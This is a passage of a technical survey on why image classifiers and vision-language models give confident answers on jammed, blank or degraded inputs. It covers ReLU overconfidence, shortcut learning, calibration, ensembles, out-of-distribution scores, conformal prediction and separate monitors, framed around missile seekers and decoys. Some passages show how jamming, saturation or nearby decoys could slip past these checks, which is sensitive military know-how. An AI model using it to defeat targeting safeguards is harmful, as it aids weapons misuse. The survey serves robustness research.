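Here p̂ is how likely each picture is, given the question, in the training data. The result is close to an answer about the most typical picture. In a *MIRAGE* experiment that fits this account, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its common diagnoses. Medical pictures often enter a training set because something was wrong with the patient. By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on pictures of military vehicles would tend to report a vehicle when it has no picture, though neither paper tested this.

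The failure is common. In *MIRAGE*, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, described missing pictures without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average across 20 subject areas. With the extra instructions that benchmark tests often add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the unmodified models answered without valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. Training on blank and wrong pictures reduced this to between 3% and 18%.

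### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks consist of layers that compute weighted sums of their inputs and then set every negative result to zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier almost certain of some class.

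The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network only multiplies and adds, so the score of class k is

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

where x is the list of pixel values, v_k a list of weights and a_k a constant. Another set of zeroed units gives other weights and constants, but there are only finitely many sets, so the space of possible inputs splits into a finite number of linear regions.

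Now multiply the input by a growing factor α. It moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left, and after some point it stays in one region for good. There, the lead of class k over class m is

α × (v_k − v_m) · x + (a_k − a_m)

The constants become negligible as α grows. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, one class's score exceeds all the others by a growing margin for almost any input, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%.

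With two classes, the confidence in the leading class is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two class scores. A lead of 0.5 gives 62% confidence. If the constant terms in the two scores are equal and the input can be scaled up tenfold without leaving its linear region, the lead becomes 5 and the confidence rises to 99.3%. The scaled picture contains no new evidence about the target, because every pixel value has grown by the same factor.

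Dividing all scores by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only raises the input size needed to produce the same confidence. Dividing by 5 lowers the lead to 1 and the confidence to 73%, but an input 50 times the original size gets 99.3% again. Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. Each unit in such a network responds to the distance between the input and a stored training example. When the input is far from every example, all the responses fall toward zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

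The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a ceiling, so, as Hein and colleagues state, it does not apply directly to images. To test how much of the effect remains, they multiplied random noise by a growing factor until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. Most of these inputs had values that no camera could deliver. But when the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the pictures still received more than 95% confidence. Multiplying evenly distributed noise by 8 and cutting it off at the ceiling leaves about 88% of the values at maximum brightness, so such a picture looks more like the output of a saturated sensor than like noise.

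Noise that had stayed within the valid range gave less extreme results. Mean confidence was 46% for the digit network and 82.5% for a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The second figure fell to 10%, an even split across the classes, when the training data included noise. High confidence on noise can also occur in networks the theorem does not cover. The digit classifier that had 91% confidence on noise in the 2016 experiments used a smooth alternative to ReLU, which puts it outside the theorem.

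Jamming can add power and raise pixel values, but fog and darkness weaken the signal. In the two-class example, an input with its values cut to a tenth has a lead of 0.05 and a confidence of 51%. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect high confidence on a merely faint picture.

Newer networks often contain layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such step keeps a network's expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input lies from the training data. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict a quantity instead of a class. In tests with small networks, outputs levelled off outside the training range with the step and kept growing without it. A classifier with bounded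 scores can still be confident, because if the bound lets one of two classes lead the other by 5, the network can assign that class a probability of 99.3%.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues give the main evidence against a general rule that confidence rises as inputs become less familiar. They trained networks on eight datasets of pictures and text, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred or noisy pictures and sketches instead of photographs. The outputs usually moved towards a constant, the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

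Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that weakens inside the network. Training aligns each layer's weights with the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that match the weights less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The network's built-in constants then determine most of the output, and these are close to the training average. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns one input growing without limit, whereas these tests mostly changed the content of inputs within their normal range.

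If the training set has equal numbers of each class, the drift towards the training average usefully lowers confidence. But if 900 of 1,000 training pictures show tanks, that average is "tank, 90%", and a seeker that loses its picture altogether could drift towards a confident answer of "tank".

Some inputs do not cause this drift, such as a picture that an attacker has designed to match the network's weights especially well. Kang and colleagues also added impulse noise, which consists of isolated wrong pixels, to photographs of faces. The predictions of a network trained to estimate age moved away from the training average toward higher ages, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. Jamming noise that shares a texture with a target could have the same effect. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues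 (2021) found that confidence on car radar data stayed high as corruption grew and accuracy fell.

### What rescaling removes

A navigation receiver or a radar can detect jamming from the signal level, but preprocessing can remove that information before the input reaches a neural network. The idea that this loss contributes to false confidence is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

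Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, uses a typical version of the step on radar pictures of vehicles. It stretches the contrast of each picture between its 1st and 99th percentiles, the values below which 1% and 99% of its pixels lie:

new value = (old value − P₁) ÷ (P₉₉ − P₁)

Doubling every old value doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the new value stays the same. Adding 100 to every old value also leaves the new value unchanged, because the increase cancels out in both. A picture at a hundredth of its normal strength therefore looks the same after stretching as it would at full strength, apart from rounding.

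Suppose a thermal camera's readings run from 2,000 to 10,000 in a clear frame. In the next frame the scene has vanished, and detector noise makes the readings vary between 5,990 and 6,010. Stretching each frame to run from about 0 to 1 magnifies the noise 400 times as much as the clear scene, so the network receives a full-contrast picture of noise.

Engineers rescale each frame for a good reason: a vehicle should look the same whether its echo is strong or weak. A navigation receiver also rescales its input, but its automatic gain control keeps a record of the amplification, which can be used to trigger an alarm. The corresponding number here is P₉₉ − P₁, which is 8,000 in the clear frame and 20 in the empty one, but a system that passes on only the stretched picture discards it.

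Hein and colleagues prepared their noise images similarly. They blurred the noise, which weakened its contrast, and then stretched the contrast back to the full range. Their networks were fairly confident on these images, but the researchers did not test the blurred noise without the stretching, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of stretching from that of the noise itself.

Some evidence of a fault survives stretching. Noise has a different texture from a scene with a vehicle in it, and a network could learn to recognise the difference. Many systems also scale all frames by the same constants, which preserves the differences in level between them. Stretching also stops inputs from growing without limit, so a jammer can't exploit the ReLU theorem just by making the whole picture brighter.

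### Answers that come from something other than the target

Training rewards a network for using any feature that separates the classes in the training data, even one that isn't part of the target. If each type of vehicle appears on different ground in the training pictures, the network can learn to classify by the ground, and its answer may then not change when the vehicle is no longer visible.

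Shaya measured how much vehicle recognition can depend on the background in two public collections of radar pictures. MSTAR, the main benchmark for more than 25 years, shows ten types of military vehicle, and networks now identify about 99% of its vehicles correctly. ATRNet-STAR is newer and larger, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained separate networks on complete pictures, pictures with a square containing the vehicle blanked out, and pictures with everything outside that square blanked out. He averaged three training runs for each condition.

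| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR test, the blank square covered 96 by 96 of the picture's 128 by 128 pixels, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A smaller square raised accuracy only slightly, to 74.9%, so the useful information was spread throughout the background. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are not always in the centre, so the position of the blank square might have helped the network identify them. To check, Shaya trained another network on that position alone, and it reached only 5.2% accuracy, far too low to explain the 63.3%.

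For the last column, the networks learned from two simple scenes and were tested on vehicles in three cluttered ones. On unused pictures from the training scenes, accuracy was 96.8% with complete pictures and 75.6% with the background alone. Both figures fell sharply on the new scenes. The network trained only on vehicles was eight percentage points more accurate there than the one trained on complete pictures, which suggests that the background learned in training had become misleading.

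Training on more radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pretrained for general use), was pretrained on about 180,000 radar pictures. With the vehicles blanked out, it was right 79.2% of the time on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, about six and four percentage points more than the first network, which had been pretrained on photographs. The two networks were almost equally accurate on complete pictures, so the usual benchmark score did not show this difference. One possible reason for it, which Shaya did not test, is that SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar pictures, and knowledge of terrain helps with that task.

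Even the angle of view can become a cue. In a further experiment, networks were trained on 30 vehicle types seen from two angles and another ten seen from only one. When tested on those ten from the missing angle, with the two angles 45° apart, the networks recognised them 9.0% of the time. Accuracy was 22.4% when no type had training pictures from the test angle. The networks labelled 89.5% of the pictures of the ten types as one of the other 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing among all 40. They had apparently learned to treat any picture from that angle as one of the 30 types they had been trained on from it.

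These results are only limited evidence about jamming. The networks in the background test were trained on blanked pictures, so the 73.3% shows that the background identifies the vehicle, not that a normally trained network would still work when the vehicle disappears. Shaya cites an earlier test by Belloni and colleagues that is closer to that situation. Masking the vehicle cut the accuracy of an already trained MSTAR classifier from 98% to 27%, and removing the background cut it to 33%, so that network needed both. Jamming that covers the whole picture would also ruin the background, while a laser spot or a local fault could leave much of it intact. Shaya writes of "confident" misidentifications but did not report the networks' confidence.

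In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested networks trained on complete, ordinary photographs. They blanked out 95% of the pixels in each test picture, leaving images that looked meaningless to people. The networks classified these images as accurately as the complete pictures, and their mean confidence rose by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the network.

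The researchers had removed pixels step by step, keeping those that best preserved the network's confidence. Randomly chosen pixels were much less informative. The network classified the selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8%. A damaged sensor would rarely leave exactly the right pixels. The experiment shows that a small part of a picture can be enough for full confidence, but not how often jamming would leave such a part.

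A model that answers questions about pictures can use the question as the shortcut. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proves that if the question nearly determines the answer, the best model that ignores the picture has only slightly more training loss than the best model overall. The difference equals the information about the answer that the picture adds to the question. Suppose the right answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 99 times out of 100. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.056, while one that reads every picture perfectly has a loss of 0, so training provides little pressure to use the picture.

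In *MIRAGE*, four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy when the researchers removed the pictures. A small model that was trained and tested on only the text of questions about chest X-rays outperformed the leading models that were given the pictures, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model was markedly less accurate when the researchers told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when it answered as if the picture were there. A question such as "What type of tank is this?" implies that there is a tank, so a model that relies on the question's text could also name a type of tank when the picture is jammed.

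## The view that the model can report its own doubt

Between receiving an image and giving an answer, a network computes hundreds or thousands of intermediate values, called features. These can change markedly when the input deteriorates, even if the network's confidence in its answer barely moves. Supporters of this view conclude that the network already contains much of the information needed for an alarm. Software can read it out without an extra sensor, which is attractive in a missile or a small drone, where space and power are scarce.

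Several recent results support the premise. *HOLE* (2025) examined how a network groups pictures by their features. Clean photographs formed 33 clusters. Under the strongest noise, the same photographs formed 128 because each class broke into fragments, and this fragmentation increased as accuracy fell. This measurement needs a whole set of pictures, but other methods work on single frames. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026), a study of robot control, adds a small network that uses the features of an unchanged image encoder to estimate the probability that each known type of corruption is present. The radar network *JointHRRP-Net* identified the jamming itself about 92% of the time, even when noise and jamming were both much stronger than the signal.

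Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested whether models that answer questions about pictures also contain unused information of this kind. Ferdous had the open model Qwen2-VL-2B identify dishes in photographs degraded by blur, glare, darkness or compression. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. The mean probability it assigned to the words of its answer was more informative. Under strong motion blur, this mean probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one in 96% of random pairings, compared with 57% for the stated confidence and 50% for chance. The model made only seven errors in that condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The model already calculates these probabilities when it answers, so using them needs no extra computation from the model, but in near darkness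 they were little better than chance.

### Doubt from noise and doubt from unfamiliarity

An answer can be doubtful because the input is too noisy to settle the question, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or because the network was never trained on such inputs, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model that learns a sine curve from examples between −π and π. The model's predictions outside that range are wrong, and a good method assigns them growing uncertainty. Training on examples from outside the range would remove this uncertainty, but more examples cannot recover a target that noise has erased from the image.

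Jamming can produce either kind of doubt, so a system that measures only one can miss a jammed frame. If the training data contain no jammed frames, a jammed frame is unfamiliar, and training has not determined how the network will respond to it. If the designer then adds thousands of frames with the same jamming, the next such frame is familiar, but the tank in it is still invisible. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may now classify the frame as normal, so the warning has to come from the class probabilities, which should be spread across the classes.

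### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every raw score by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

confidence in class c = e^(score of c ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(score of each class ÷ T)

With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and car become 2, 0.5 and 0. Tank's confidence drops from 94% to 74%, while truck gets 16% and car 10%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* established the method as a remedy for overconfidence. The designer chooses the T that gives the right answers the highest overall probability on labeled pictures that the network did not train on.

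The division in temperature scaling takes almost no computing time. In *Invascal*, Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a network that labels each point recorded by a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The network processed 70.8 frames per second without temperature scaling and 71.3 with it, a difference too small to matter.

Temperature scaling should correct general overconfidence on inputs like those used to choose T, which may include light haze. It probably won't single out a frame of pure noise, because the same T applies to every frame. A seeker that reports 97% for both a clear tank and noise will report the same lower figure for both. Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. In one of Ferdous's runs, the model was underconfident on clear pictures, so the best T was 0.5, which doubled the scores. In near darkness, where most answers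 were wrong, the higher confidence increased the calibration error from 65 to 76 percentage points.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used much higher temperatures, up to 1,000, to recognise unfamiliar pictures. At T = 1, confidence depends mainly on the closest rival class. A class that leads its two rivals by 3 and 4 gets 94%, and one that leads them by 3 and 20 gets 95%. At T = 1,000 the two percentages are nearly equal, but their order depends on the sum of the leads, 7 in the first case and 23 in the second. The method also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence and runs the network again, because this tends to raise confidence more for familiar pictures.

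For one network with 100 classes, a threshold on ordinary confidence that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted 95% of noise images. With both changes, it accepted 0.2% of the noise images. The researchers had tuned the method on 1,000 images of the same noise, although they report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. The method still accepted 44% of one set of unfamiliar photographs. The method should therefore detect noise jamming more reliably than a new type of ship.

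### Comparing several answers

An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network, or member, processes the frame, and the system averages their probabilities. It can then separate the two kinds of doubt with entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

disagreement = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the members' answers

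For two classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. The following invented cases show what an ensemble would output when classifying an object as a tank or a truck.

| Frame | Members' confidence in "tank" | Average | Entropy of average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar noise hides the vehicle | All 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| The vehicle is of an unfamiliar type | Half 99%, half 1% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
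| Jamming resembles a tank | All 97% | 97% | 0.19 bits | 0 |

High entropy would give a warning for the hidden vehicle and the unfamiliar one, and disagreement would identify the unfamiliar one. In the last case every member makes the same mistake, so neither number gives a warning. This can easily happen because the members usually share their training data and preprocessing. If most of the training pictures show tanks, all the members may answer "tank" when the picture disappears. A decoy that looks like a ship to every member would also go undetected. An ensemble is more likely to catch an error when its members rely on different accidental details, as two separately trained networks did in the experiment by Carter and colleagues.

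An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computing as one network, unless they run in parallel on additional hardware. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. It switches off a random selection of units, records the answer, and repeats with other selections. This saves memory but not time. In tests by Turacan and colleagues, 50 passes cut the speed from 70.8 to 3.6 frames per second on a powerful graphics card. The sampled answers can also agree when the input is unfamiliar. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a network trained on handwritten digits gave very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing, even with dropout sampling.

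### Measuring how unusual an input is

A distance score compares a frame's features with those of the training frames. The designer calculates the mean feature values μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new frame with features z, the system computes

d² = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)

for each class and keeps the smallest result. This is the test that a tracking filter uses to reject an implausible measurement, applied to features instead of positions.

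Suppose a network has two independent features that average 10 and 2 for tanks, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A frame with values 10.5 and 4 has d² = 0.5² + 4² = 16.25. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of 9.2 rejects one genuine tank frame in 100, so this frame triggers the alarm unless it is close to another class. A density score instead estimates how common such features were in training. One variant measures the distance to the most similar stored training frames, which avoids the Gaussian assumption but requires memory and a search.

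Distance scores should catch a new type of ship and noise that produces unusual features. Kang and colleagues observed that an input's signal can fade inside the network, and distance scores may miss such an input if the remaining values lie near the mean of a class. The scores will also miss a decoy whose features match those of a real target.

The energy score needs only the raw class scores:

energy = −log Σ e^(score of each class)

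Softmax assigns tank 94% whether the scores are 4, 1 and 0 or −6, −9 and −10, but the energy is −4.1 in the first case and +5.9 in the second because it also depends on how high the scores are. Low energy is treated as a sign of familiar input, so energy should help detect a faint or foggy frame that leaves every class with a low score. A saturated detector could have the opposite effect, because very bright input can raise the scores and make the frame look especially familiar.

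Reconstruction error requires an additional network, an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the input into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs should rebuild them well and others poorly. The average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction serves as the alarm score.

*MCROOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) applied this to an indoor radar meant to recognise people sitting, standing or walking. One encoder feeds three decoders, one for each activity. The system rejects a frame only if all three reconstruction errors exceed their thresholds. The unfamiliar objects included fans, toy cars, swinging curtains and vacuum cleaners. A random frame of a person had a lower error than a random frame of an object in 92% to 97% of pairings, depending on the activity.

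These results depended heavily on a preprocessing step that adds up 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds of data, to make a person's breathing visible. Without it, the figure for seated people fell to 13%, far below chance. *HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) describes a successor that adds up ten seconds of data, which is fine for a room sensor but too long for a missile on its final approach.

*HOOD* also compares computing times for a test set of about 320,000 radar frames. All the methods except reconstruction used the same 34-layer classifier.

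| Method | Time for the test set |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 298 s |
| Energy score | 288 s |
| High temperature with altered pixels | 1,209 s |
| Distance in feature space | 3,599 s |
| Reconstruction error | 67 s |

The distance method tested here also alters the input and combines several layers, which accounts for some of its computing time. Reconstruction was fastest because its network is small, but it adds a second network, whereas a seeker that already runs a classifier can compute the energy score with almost no extra processing. The second network may still be small enough to be practical. The detector in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) can work without its decoder by computing an energy score from the compressed code, and the encoder takes up only 641 kB.

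None of the three radar studies tested jamming. Reconstruction error should catch irregular noise, because a short code cannot store the value of every random pixel, but it may miss a blank frame after a dropout, because a uniform picture is easy to rebuild. An unusual input is also not necessarily a fault. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) uses a related network to find radar targets, which stand out as unfamiliar against clutter and noise.

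### Training the network to recognise missing evidence

An evidential network estimates how much support it has for its answer, along with the answer itself. In the version by Turacan and colleagues, one output gives the preferences among the classes and another gives a strength s. With K classes, the final probability is

probability of class c = (1 + s × preference for c) ÷ (K + s)

and the share of doubt due to missing evidence, called vacuity, is K ÷ (K + s). Suppose the preferences are 90% for tank, 9% for truck and 1% for car. With a strength of 30, tank gets 85% and the vacuity is 9%. With a strength of 1, tank gets only 48% and the vacuity is 75%.

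Vacuity does not measure conflict between classes. If a blurred shape could be a tank or a truck, a network can have strong evidence for both, so vacuity is low even though the entropy of the probabilities is high. In principle, high vacuity should indicate an unfamiliar input, and high entropy familiar noise that leaves several classes possible.

Turacan and colleagues train the strength output to be high where the network gives the correct class a high probability. Their method needs only one pass and ran at 64.9 frames per second, 8% slower than the plain network. Older evidential training can damage perception. On one dataset, it reduced the overlap between the areas labelled as people and the areas where people were from 63.7% to 3.7%, even though the calibration error fell. Turacan's method kept the overlap at 63.5%. But training still determines the strength only for inputs like the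 training data, so an unfamiliar jammed frame could receive a high strength by accident.

*Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) compared the ensemble and the evidential approach on a car radar that estimates the directions of two neighbouring targets, and found that each had an advantage. The ensemble's uncertainty varied over a wider range on unfamiliar data, while the evidential network separated familiar from unfamiliar data more uniformly.

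Designers can reduce the gap by including jammed examples in training. They can label these examples "do not know", or train the network to divide its probability evenly among the real classes when it receives them, a method called outlier exposure. Hein and colleagues removed one network's false confidence on noise this way. The method adds no time in operation, but someone has to record or simulate the jamming.

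If every jammed training frame is labelled "do not know", the network learns to reject many frames in which the target is still recognisable. An alternative is to keep the true label on every frame. When jamming hides all differences between four equally common vehicles, the training loss is lowest if the network gives each of them 25%. When part of the target remains visible, the network can learn to keep a higher confidence. Either approach should catch jamming, fog or dropout that resembles the training examples, but neither ensures a warning about a new kind of interference.

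### Letting the model decline

Models that answer in words can be given the option to abstain. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, asked five small open models to identify an object marked by a red box. The models chose from four answers, and one version of the test added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". On blank grey pictures, four models always chose this option and the other chose it 85% of the time. Without it, four of the five had a mean confidence of 69% to 84% on the same pictures. Adding the option takes only a few extra words in the prompt.

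The effect of offering an option to abstain depends on its wording and on the model. One model's abstention rate on blank pictures fell from 85% to 45% when the option read "I don't know" instead of a longer wording. Another model chose the longer option for 96% of clear pictures, which made the option useless as an alarm. On yes-or-no questions, four of the models almost never abstained and nearly always answered "no" when the picture was blank. A system that asks "Is this a tank?" could therefore report that there is no tank when its camera picture is blank. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) also found that some models rarely chose an "Unknown" option on heavily degraded pictures, while others chose it often.

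Other methods use a threshold to decide whether to accept an answer. One asks the model in a second pass whether its answer is true. Another, semantic entropy, has the model answer several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Like an ensemble, it detects disagreement but misses an error that the model repeats every time.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, intervene before the model answers. They identify internal features that are more active when the model correctly declines to answer, and others that are more active when it answers correctly. They then strengthen three of the declining features and weaken three of the answering features. They limit this change on inputs that do not already activate the declining features. On one benchmark, the method balanced answers and refusals better than uncertainty thresholds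 did. It worked less well when the picture was usable but the right answer was missing from the options. The examples used to find the features involved mismatched pictures, absent objects, false assumptions and missing options, so they give little reason to expect the same features to respond to jamming.

A different check looks for answers that don't depend on the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) removes the relevant part of a picture and measures how much the answer changes. It describes wrong answers, given with more than 99% confidence, that hardly changed. A confidence threshold high enough to catch these errors would also reject almost every correct answer. A seeker could run a second pass on a blank frame and compare the answer with the one for the current frame. If the two were the same, the current frame might have contributed nothing. But a network that mistakes jamming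 for a tank is responding to the frame, so this check would miss its error.

### A guarantee that depends on the calibration data

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any trained network but requires a separate calibration set of inputs with known answers. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) gives the general procedure, which is easiest to follow with a classifier.

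Suppose there are 99 calibration frames and the designer accepts a 10% risk of missing the right class. For each frame, the error score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave the right class. The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(number of frames + 1) × (1 − accepted risk) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

rounding up if necessary. If the 90th score is 0.8, every class with a probability of at least 20% enters the set for a new frame. Probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% give the set "tank" alone. With 48%, 27% and 25%, all three classes remain, which warns the system that it cannot tell them apart. The extra computing time is negligible.

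If the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration frames, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is. The formal condition for this guarantee is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test frames would not change their joint probability.

Even when this condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all frames. If 960 of 1,000 frames are clear and 40 are jammed, the sets could contain the right class for 93% of the clear frames but only 18% of the jammed ones and still reach 90% overall. If the calibration data contain no jamming, there is no guarantee for jammed frames. A frame of noise that the network labels "tank" with 97% confidence produces a set containing only "tank", so the system raises no alarm.

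Chenni and colleagues measured such a failure in a system that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera picture. The network locates 11 points on the spacecraft, and the conformal method draws a circle around each. The possible answers are all the positions and orientations that place all 11 points inside their circles. Sometimes no answer fits, which serves as an alarm. But after calibration on computer-generated pictures, up to 43.5% of real test pictures produced a set of answers that looked valid but excluded the true one. The researchers then made the computer-generated calibration pictures look like real ones, which reduced these silent errors to at most 3.3%. This required unlabelled real pictures from the same lighting conditions, but no labelled ones. Applying this remedy to jamming would similarly require recordings of the jamming.

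Separate thresholds for each condition can also help. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* used a related method, conformal risk control, to limit the average share of missed objects to 20%. With a common threshold for all weathers, the detector missed 25% in fog, and with one calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate night thresholds brought the share back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. The system also has to identify the current condition, and the researchers' attempts to do this from the camera alone did not reliably detect fog.

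Rare conditions leave few examples for calibration. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that guarantees for separate groups become uninformative when a group is small. With eight jammed frames and a 10% risk, the formula requires the ninth-smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the only prediction set with a guarantee contains every class. The guarantee can also fail when the mix of targets changes, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found when class proportions changed.

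Even a valid guarantee cannot make a completely blind sensor's output useful. *SCORE* (2026), on flight through enclosed spaces in poor visibility, applies conformal prediction to measured distances from obstacles. It concludes that no finite safety margin can guarantee coverage where a sensor is blinded, so the system needs another sensor that can still observe that part of the scene.

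## The view that a separate monitor must raise the alarm

A network's answer and its confidence come from the same features, so a network that misreads a ruined frame can easily assign high confidence to its mistake. Supporters of a separate monitor conclude that no component should be the only check on its own reliability, and that other equipment should decide whether the system may use the network's output. That equipment can be simple because it only has to measure whether the sensor still delivers information, which doesn't require a description of a tank. The contrast range of a thermal camera, which dropped from 8,000 to 20 in the earlier example, would reveal an empty frame even if the network's output was "tank, 97%".

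*Degradation-Aware Cooperative Multi-Modal GNSS-Denied Localization Leveraging LiDAR-Based Robot Detections* (Pritzl, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for robots that find their position by lining up lidar scans. The software looks for the position with the smallest matching error, and a matrix called the Hessian describes how steeply that error rises in each direction. In a long, smooth tunnel, the error rises steeply if the estimate moves sideways but hardly at all if it moves lengthwise, so the scan contains almost no information about how far along the tunnel the robot is. The Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, which measures the steepness in the flattest direction, is then close to zero. If it falls below a threshold, the system treats the lidar position as unreliable.

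Some simple measurements work less well. A common check on cameras counts the distinctive points in the image, but Pritzl and colleagues note that this count may be a poor guide to the position error, since even a few points can be enough for a good position estimate.

### Three checks in series

A seeker could place several checks between the network and the guidance system, passing the network's output only if the sensor is healthy, a conventional tracker holds lock on the same object and an independent sensor agrees. The health check should catch a saturated detector or an empty frame. The tracker should detect when smoke hides the target but leaves the rest of the picture intact. A second sensor, such as a radar, may expose a decoy that gets past both the camera and the tracker.

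To compare two sensors, the system needs to know how far apart their measurements can be by chance. Suppose the camera locates the target along one axis with a standard error of 5 m and the radar with 10 m. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) = 11.2 m. A limit of 29 m then flags 1 in 100 pairs of measurements of the same target. A larger gap shows that at least one sensor is wrong or that they have found different objects. The system needs a third sensor or a health measurement to tell which one to believe. A decoy less than 29 m from the real target would usually pass.

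Checks in series reduce silent errors but reject more good frames. Suppose each of the three checks misses 10% of ruined frames and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, all independently. A ruined frame gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time. But a good frame has to pass all three, so the system wrongly rejects 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of good frames.

If a frame had to pass only two of the three checks, the system would lose only about 0.1% of good frames but accept 2.8% of ruined ones. This seems a reasonable compromise when there are no decoys. But a good flare passes the health check and holds the tracker's lock, so a majority vote would accept the frame even if the radar check failed, and the radar is the only sensor that might expose the flare. There is a separate dispute about what a weapon should do when the checks fail.

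### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance adds a backup that takes over when the monitor raises the alarm. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one that engineers cannot fully verify. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) gave an early account of it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, after initial work on feedback control and radar systems. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the design in Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem.

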